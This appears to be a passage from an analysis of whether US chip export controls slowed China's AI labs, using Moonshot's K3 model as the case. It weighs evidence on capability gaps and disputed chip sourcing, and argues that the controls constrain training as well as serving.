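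The reply is that controls can slow a lab down without stopping it. In a preliminary, unofficial result on Epoch's index of model capabilities, K3 was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. thezvi's median guess was that K3 was six months behind the best American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that British and American government institutes also found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models. But thezvi also thought the gap had never been smaller, which counts against the expectation that the controls would widen it.

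The dispute over Moonshot's chips complicates both arguments. If Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells, as the White House alleges, K3 does not show what a lab can do without them. It would be evidence that the US had trouble enforcing its rules, or that those rules allowed labs to rent the chips abroad. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

Somaia suggested that a strong model and a shortage can coexist because a small lab can reduce the computing power needed to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one". The blog ciphertalk similarly argues that export controls pushed Chinese labs to write better software but left the United States with its main advantage, the capacity to serve models at scale. Dean Ball thinks a lack of chips for serving customers is part of the reason China allows its companies to give their models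 away. It makes sense that a lab could train a strong model and still struggle to serve it, because it can fit a training run to the chips it has and let it go on for months, but it can't control demand on launch day.

The design of the controls, however, suggests that they may limit training at least as much as service. They have mainly restricted arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, and for a long time they let China buy H20s, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than H100s for serving. The smaller rentals that the November rule still allows also suit serving better than training. The effects on service are easier to see, because customers notice within hours if Moonshot puts its few strong chips into training and serves customers with the rest, while people outside the company may never know if it has to make K4 smaller or train it three months later.
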